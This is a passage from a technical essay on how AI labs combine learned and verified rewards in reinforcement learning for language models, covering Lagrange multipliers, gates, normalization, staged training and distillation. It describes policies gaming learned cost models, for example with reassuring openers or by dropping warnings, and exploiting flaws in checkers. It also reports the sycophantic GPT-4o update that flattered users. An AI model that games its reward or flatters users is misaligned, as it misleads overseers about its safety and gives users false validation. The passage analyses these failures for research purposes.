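None of these experiments used a multiplier to maximize a preference score while keeping a checker's pass rate above a threshold, the problem posed at the start of the previous section. CGPO uses both kinds of reward on its mathematics and coding prompts, but with gates instead of multipliers. Constrained GRPO has a multiplier on verified correctness, but its main objective on mathematics is short solutions, which a program can measure exactly. A reward model can be overoptimized, and neither study shows how a multiplier would respond to that.

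### When the policy games the constraint

Much of the research constrains a learned cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, adjusts its multiplier using a moving average of the cost model's scores. Peng, Guo and colleagues also use a learned cost for their stricter, per-response constraint. A threshold on such a score limits only what the cost model detects, so a policy can satisfy it by learning to avoid detection.

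The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization can turn small flaws in any learned score into systematic exploitation. A rising multiplier can make this worse, because each increase raises the benefit of lowering the cost score by any means, including exploiting the score's flaws.

Suppose a reassuring opening sentence lowers the cost score by 3 without making the response any safer. A response with a true cost of 2 then scores −1 and meets a limit of 0. Once the policy learns to add such sentences, the measured average falls below the limit, the multiplier drops, and training goes back to maximizing helpfulness. A fixed weight would still penalize any harm the cost model could detect.

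The cost model's sensitivity to words could have a similar effect. If it penalizes "dangerous" wherever the word appears, the policy can lower its cost by leaving out warnings, which would make its responses less safe.

The large fall in harmful responses in *Safe RLHF* is more convincing than a fall in the cost score would be, because crowdworkers labeled the responses directly. The researchers also collected new responses and retrained the cost model in each round, so it could learn to detect exploits the policy had learned. Its accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, so the task may have become harder as training went on.

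Verified correctness is a better candidate for a constraint because a program that checks answers isn't affected by tone or reassurance. But a multiplier would also increase the reward for exploiting any flaw in the checker. If the policy can't reach 95% accuracy by answering correctly, each update increases the reward for wrong answers that the checker accepts. The pass rate that controls the multiplier counts those answers as correct, so the developer needs a second check outside the training reward to detect them.

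## What AI labs report about combining rewards

In most published recipes, each prompt has one main kind of reward, and learned and verified scores rarely apply to the same response. This is true even of R1, although DeepSeek's formula writes the reward as a sum. When both scores apply, developers may add them, use one to limit the other, or change the mix during training.

### One kind of reward per prompt

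Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with rule-based rewards on tasks with checkable solutions, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). It scored general tasks with generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate a response in words before scoring it. Alibaba similarly trained Qwen3 in 2025 with rules for some tasks, a language model with a reference answer for others, and a preference-trained reward model where there was no reference answer.

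In its report on Tülu 3, the research institute Ai2 advised against adding a reward model's score to a working checker. For Olmo 3, released a year later, it scored chat responses with a language-model judge, mathematics with rules, and code with unit tests. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on verified rewards first and on preferences in a later stage. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, in 2026, it switched to the single mixed run described earlier.

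Sorting prompts in this way still produces a weighted sum, with the data mixture as the weights. If a share s of the prompts has a checker and the rest have a reward model, training maximizes

s·(average v on checkable prompts) + (1 − s)·(average p on other prompts)

A developer who adds more chat prompts to a batch therefore lowers the weight on correctness, perhaps without meaning to.

However, the weight affects which response is best only when the same response gets both scores. If each prompt has only one reward, the best response to a mathematics problem is the same whether mathematics makes up 20% or 80% of the batch. Changing s affects the final result only because all the prompts update the same parameters and training time is limited.

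Using the rewards on separate prompts also reduces the problem of their different scales. GRPO standardizes scores within each prompt's group of responses, so a reward model with scores from 0 to 20 doesn't outweigh a 0/1 checker that scores different prompts. Moonshot's algorithm for K2.5 and Ai2's for Olmo 3 subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the spread of each reward still matters.

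The share of prompts can be a poor guide to the actual weight. Suppose 80% of the prompts are mathematics problems and 20% are chat. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all right or all wrong has no effect on the update. If 60% of the mathematics groups are like this and every chat group does affect the update, the groups that count are 32% of the total for mathematics and 20% for chat, a split of about 62 to 38.

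Response length can shift the balance the other way. Moonshot averages its training objective over all the tokens in a batch, so a long response counts for more than a short one. In the supervised dataset for *DeepSeek-R1*, mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens and general ones 1,420. At those lengths, if chat made up 20% of the prompts and mathematics the rest, chat responses would contain less than 6% of the tokens.

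Using a different reward for each kind of prompt also can't directly teach the policy to combine two qualities. If code is rewarded only for passing tests and chat only for pleasant writing, the readability of the code depends on what the policy carries over from chat. A developer who wants a program to be both correct and readable may still need to give the same program two scores.

### Adding scores to one response

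DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is a simple example of adding rewards together. DeepSeek tested its effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained on R1's outputs. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With it, the model's language stayed consistent and its mathematics scores were about the same, but its coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward despite this because people find consistent text easier to read.

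OpenAI has described a more careful way to choose weights. In 2024, Tong Mu and colleagues at the company published a method for safety training called rule-based rewards. Despite the name, a language model judges whether a response follows each rule. The total reward is

R = r + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

where r is an ordinary reward model's score and φᵢ is the estimated probability that a statement about the response is true, such as "the response is judgmental". The researchers generated ideal, flawed and unacceptable responses to each prompt. They then fitted the weights wᵢ so that the total reward would rank the responses in that order.

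Because the fit includes r, the weights adapt to the reward model's scale. There are few weights, so fitting them takes minutes on a laptop. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safe behavior against needless refusals, while a baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7. OpenAI said it had used such rewards since GPT-4. But the weights are fitted only to the responses in the fitting data, so the method still has the usual weakness of fixed weights on an unbounded score.

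Moonshot also reports using K2.5's generative reward models, which produce learned scores, "on top of verified reward signals" for coding agents, search agents and other tasks. These models judge qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of what an agent produces. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria, called rubrics, to make any one of them harder to exploit. Its description doesn't specify whether it adds the learned and verified scores, multiplies them or ranks one above the other. As the earlier sections showed, this choice can change which response wins.

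### LongCat-Flash and the limits of normalization

The Chinese company Meituan gives more detail about its model LongCat-Flash. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, list the rewards for each kind of task:

| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answer, length |
| Code | Correct program, length |
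| Instruction following | Rule-based check, rubric score |
| General writing | Preference score, rubric score, length |

A generative reward model provides the rubric scores, so the reward for instruction following combines the result of a program's check with a learned score. The rewards for mathematics and code don't include a preference score.

Meituan's method, RDPO, processes these rewards in two steps before adding them. The first step is a compromise between GDPO's standardized scores and G3PO's ranks. For each reward, RDPO sorts the responses to a prompt by score and takes the logarithm of one plus the scaled gap between neighboring scores, which shrinks large gaps more than small ones. It then spreads the responses over a fixed range in proportion to the shrunken gaps and converts their positions into scores on a bell curve, so one extreme score has less influence than it would under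 GDPO.

However, this step doesn't fix the problem of tiny preferences, because the formula divides each gap by the total of all the gaps in the group. Learned scores between 0.50 and 0.54 therefore spread over the same range as scores between 0 and 1, even if the differences are only noise.

The second step, called whitening, removes correlations between the rewards. Bai and colleagues want to avoid counting the same information twice, for example when a preference score and a rubric score both reward a thorough answer. But with two rewards, whitening does less than its description suggests. If the normalized rewards A₁ and A₂ have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the sum after whitening is

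(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ)

With two rewards, whitening multiplies both by the same factor, so it changes the size of the update but not the ranking of the responses or the balance between the rewards. Three of the four tasks have two rewards, so for them whitening mostly acts as a weight on the whole task. When the rewards have a correlation of −0.5, whitening makes the advantages 41% larger, which gives more influence to tasks whose rewards conflict.

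Whitening can change the balance among the three rewards for general writing. If the preference and rubric scores have a correlation of 0.6 and length is uncorrelated with both, whitening multiplies the first two by 0.79 and length by 1. This raises length's weight relative to each of the others by about a quarter.

The full method did better than GRPO on writing and on two sets of open-ended prompts. On the harder set, the model trained with the full method won 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 65.8% for GRPO and 49.4% for the starting model. Mathematics and coding results were mixed. On AIME 2024, both methods scored slightly below the starting model's 86.3%.

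The writing gains did not appear in Meituan's earlier small-scale test, where the smaller model's win rate on creative writing prompts fell from 30.1% before training to 26.1% with GRPO, 24.0% with GDPO and 21.5% with RDPO. The large-scale comparison left out GDPO, so it doesn't show how much RDPO improves on standardizing each reward separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a reward mixture in a released product was OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The mixture included several learned signals. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published a detailed explanation in early May.

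OpenAI explained that it trains models on many reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

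The covariance law from an earlier section shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery deliberately. Let f measure how flattering a response is, r₁ be the primary reward and r₂ the user ratings, added with weight w. For a small update, flattery increases if

Cov(f, r₁) + w·Cov(f, r₂) > 0

Suppose the first covariance is −0.02 and the second is 0.03. Flattery then declines if w is below about 0.67 and grows if w is above it, even though the primary reward and its nominal weight stay the same. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights or say how it combined the signals.

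The usual tests missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such a trial is a weak check on a model trained on user ratings, because flattery can improve both the ratings and the trial results. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. It released the update because of the positive results and later called that decision a mistake.

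OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned testing and release decisions, and its explanation did not include a new formula for combining rewards. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even without a clear measurement. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test new versions early.

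### Gates in production recipes

Several labs let one reward count fully only if another is high enough. In LongCat-Flash, for example, the preference score can't make up for a poor rubric score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and when the rubric score is below 0.5, Bai and colleagues replace the preference score with the lower of the two. A response with a rubric score of 0.4 and a preference score of 0.9 gets 0.4 for both. If a response fails a criterion marked as essential, both scores become 0.

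At a rubric score of 0.5, the limit disappears and the preference score returns to 0.9. Raising the rubric score from 0.49 to 0.5 therefore raises the sum of the two from 0.98 to 1.4, before normalization. The same rule applies to the length reward, so a short but wrong program can't earn the full length reward. Meituan's experiments compare ways of normalizing rewards and don't isolate the gate's effect.

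Moonshot used a gate for response length in *Kimi K1.5* (2025). Within each group of responses to a prompt, it calculated

ℓ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length score ℓ is 0.5 for the shortest response and −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives ℓ as a bonus or penalty. A wrong response receives ℓ only if it is negative, so it can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. Moonshot added ℓ to the main reward with a weight, and introduced it gradually because a length penalty could slow early training.

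### A threshold without a multiplier

None of the production recipes described here uses a learned Lagrange multiplier. The closest is Toggle, which Moonshot describes in its K2.5 report and tested on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Toggle shortens a model's reasoning on a problem only when the model already solves that problem often enough.

Training alternates between two phases. In one, the policy gets the ordinary reward and can use as many tokens as the system allows. In the other, each problem has a token budget based on the lengths of correct responses at the start of training. A correct response that goes over budget gets a reward of 0, but only if the policy's accuracy on that problem is at or above a threshold c.

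Suppose c is 0.75 and 14 of 16 responses are correct, but 4 of those 14 are too long. The policy meets the threshold, so only the 10 short correct responses get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.625, so those 10 have an advantage of 0.375 and the other 6 have an advantage of −0.625. Training therefore discourages a long correct response as strongly as a wrong one. If only 10 of the 16 responses were correct, the policy would miss the threshold and every correct response would have a positive advantage, whatever its length.

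Like constrained training, Toggle uses feedback, because it stops the pressure to be brief when accuracy falls too low. But it has no multiplier that grows as the shortfall continues, and it lifts the limit in the same way whether accuracy is 74% or 10%. Toggle also applies its threshold to each problem separately, not to the average over all problems.

Moonshot introduced Toggle's alternating phases because models trained under rigid token budgets later failed to use extra tokens on hard problems. Toggle reduced output length by 25% to 30% on average with almost no loss of performance. But the second objective was length rather than a preference score, as in the constrained GRPO experiments on mathematics.

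### Changing the rewards from stage to stage

Developers can also change the mix of rewards over time. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, on rule-based rewards alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero to prevent reward hacking.

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. Supervised training on a small set of readable solutions produced Dev1, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks turned it into Dev2. DeepSeek then trained Dev3 on a supervised dataset of about 800,000 items, which combined correct answers from the second stage with general examples. The last stage of reinforcement learning added the preference rewards. The table shows two chat benchmarks, a mathematics competition and a rating for competitive programming.

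| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7% | 53.6% | 77.9% | 1444 |
| Dev1 | 50.1% | 77.0% | 59.0% | 1534 |
| Dev2 | 55.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 1687 |
| Dev3 | 62.1% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 1746 |
| R1 | 87.6% | 92.3% | 79.8% | 2029 |

The last stage greatly improved the chat scores, and the reasoning scores also rose. This is encouraging, but the preference rewards were used only in the last 400 steps, and the gains in programming could have come from the 1,300 steps before them. The table can't show whether the last 400 steps reversed some of those gains.

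When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell, which was evidence that training with it for longer would be harmful. Limiting the number of steps is a crude version of the caps Moskovitz and colleagues used. It stops training before the policy has fully exploited the reward model, but the right number of steps depends on the model, the data and the learning rate.

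The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained with much the same recipe as R1. Alibaba found that Qwen3's reasoning mode did worse on AIME 2024 and on a coding benchmark after the last two training stages, which taught the model to answer with or without long reasoning and trained it on general tasks. The developers suspected that the wider range of tasks had weakened its specialized skills, and accepted the loss to get a more versatile model.

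Moonshot used the opposite schedule for K2.5's agent swarm, in which one model divides a task among several copies that work in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, gives the reward as

R = task result + λ₁·(parallel work) + λ₂·(finished subtasks)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that Moonshot reduces to zero during training. They encourage the model to try delegating work early on, and removing them later keeps the model from earning points by starting unnecessary subtasks.

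The two schedules suit different purposes. Moonshot wants the model to work in parallel only if that improves the result, so it can remove the extra rewards once the model has learned to delegate. DeepSeek wants the finished model to be pleasant to use, and it might become less so if training ended with a long period on verified rewards alone.

### Specialists merged into one model

A developer can also train a separate model for each goal and merge them. The Chinese company Z.ai trained specialist models in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat for GLM-4.5 in 2025, then used their outputs to train one model. For GLM-5 in 2026, it ran reinforcement learning for these three areas one after another and used models from earlier stages as teachers to recover skills that later stages had weakened.

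DeepSeek made a similar change in 2026. Its previous model, V3.2, had combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new model replaces this stage entirely with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, each with its own prompts and rewards. A student model then writes responses, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the specialists. The loss is

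loss = Σ wᵢ·KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i, and the weight wᵢ reflects how important that specialist is.

The rewards have disappeared from this formula, but under some conditions it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and every specialist is a teacher on the same prompt. The best student then has

π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · …

Suppose also that each specialist is the best policy for its own reward Rᵢ, starting from the same reference model and with the same KL penalty. By the formula from the first section, πᵢ(y) is then proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(Rᵢ(y)/β). Substituting this gives

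π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + …)/β)

The merged policy is exactly the one that training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce. For example, suppose one specialist is trained on tests and another on the learned score, both with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives programs A, B and C equal probabilities. Merging the specialists with equal weights gives a student that writes A 38% of the time, B 38% and C 23%. Training directly on the weighted sum with a = 0.5 gave the same result.

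DeepSeek's method probably doesn't work quite like this. DeepSeek reports that the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics. The training system also sorts samples by teacher, which suggests that each prompt has one teacher. In that case, the weights act across prompts, like the data mixture in an ordinary training run.

Distillation still has practical advantages. DeepSeek reports that it largely avoids the performance loss that is common in mixed reinforcement learning. A specialist's full set of token probabilities also provides much more information than one reward for a whole response. And a developer can stop training a chat specialist when it starts to exploit its reward model, while the mathematics specialist keeps training. But distillation doesn't remove faults that a specialist has already learned, so a chat specialist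 that flatters users will teach the student to flatter them too.

### Using verified answers to train the judge

Some labs now use verified rewards to improve the learned ones. In its announcement of K2, the predecessor of K2.5, Kimi said the key challenge was applying reinforcement learning to both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. K2 judges its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs using a set of rubrics. Its responses to checkable prompts provide new training data for the judge. Kimi hopes that as the judge gets better at recognizing correct answers, it will also get better at evaluating a research report or a story.

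DeepSeek-V4 goes further in combining the two roles. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single score with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and says they need only a small, diverse set of human annotations. But a policy that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it makes when writing. Reasoning before scoring is also not enough to prevent exploitation, since the essay refusals fooled several judges in an earlier experiment.

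In experiments with research models, Aggarwal and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used verified rewards to train a language model as a judge, then trained a policy on the judge's comparisons of the policy's responses. This worked better than either a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker on mathematics and physics problems, and it also improved instruction following. The judge had to train on responses from the policy it would later score. Without that training, even the much larger gpt-oss-120b was a less effective judge.

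Using a single judge avoids adding rewards on two scales, but it gives up the checker's independence. Aggarwal and colleagues have some evidence that this can be worthwhile. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's model o3 gave different verdicts on a mathematical answer, and o3 was right in 94% of them according to human labels. The answers were complex, such as matrices and piecewise functions, and rule-based checkers are especially weak on these. The result doesn't show that a judge would be safer than unit tests or a simple comparison of numbers once a policy trains against it.

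### What the labs leave out

Developers that release their models' weights have published the most detailed recipes, while companies with closed models have disclosed less. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions both verifiable rewards and generative reward models but gives no formula for combining them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists human feedback and training based on written principles among its methods, also without reward weights. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update confirmed that the rewards' relative weights matter but didn't state them.

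Even the open recipes often omit the numbers needed to reproduce the trade-off between rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out that Moonshot names the parts of its agent-swarm reward but doesn't describe the algorithm, data and tests in enough detail for others to repeat the training. DeepSeek's reward formula for R1 has no explicit weights, and its formula for V4 includes weights but doesn't give their values.

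Labs also say little about why they chose a sum over a gate or a constraint. Bai and colleagues write that adding raw rewards is straightforward and effective when their scales are comparable, and present their own method as a lightweight improvement. An advantage of Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards is that refitting a few weights is quick. Neither point is evidence that a sum gives better results than the alternatives.

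Cost may matter more when choosing a judge than when choosing a formula, because a weighted sum takes almost no computation, while a language model has to read every response it scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared judges, including expensive models such as Grok 4.20, on tasks scored with rubrics. It found that inexpensive judges could produce policies nearly as good as those trained with the best judge tested.
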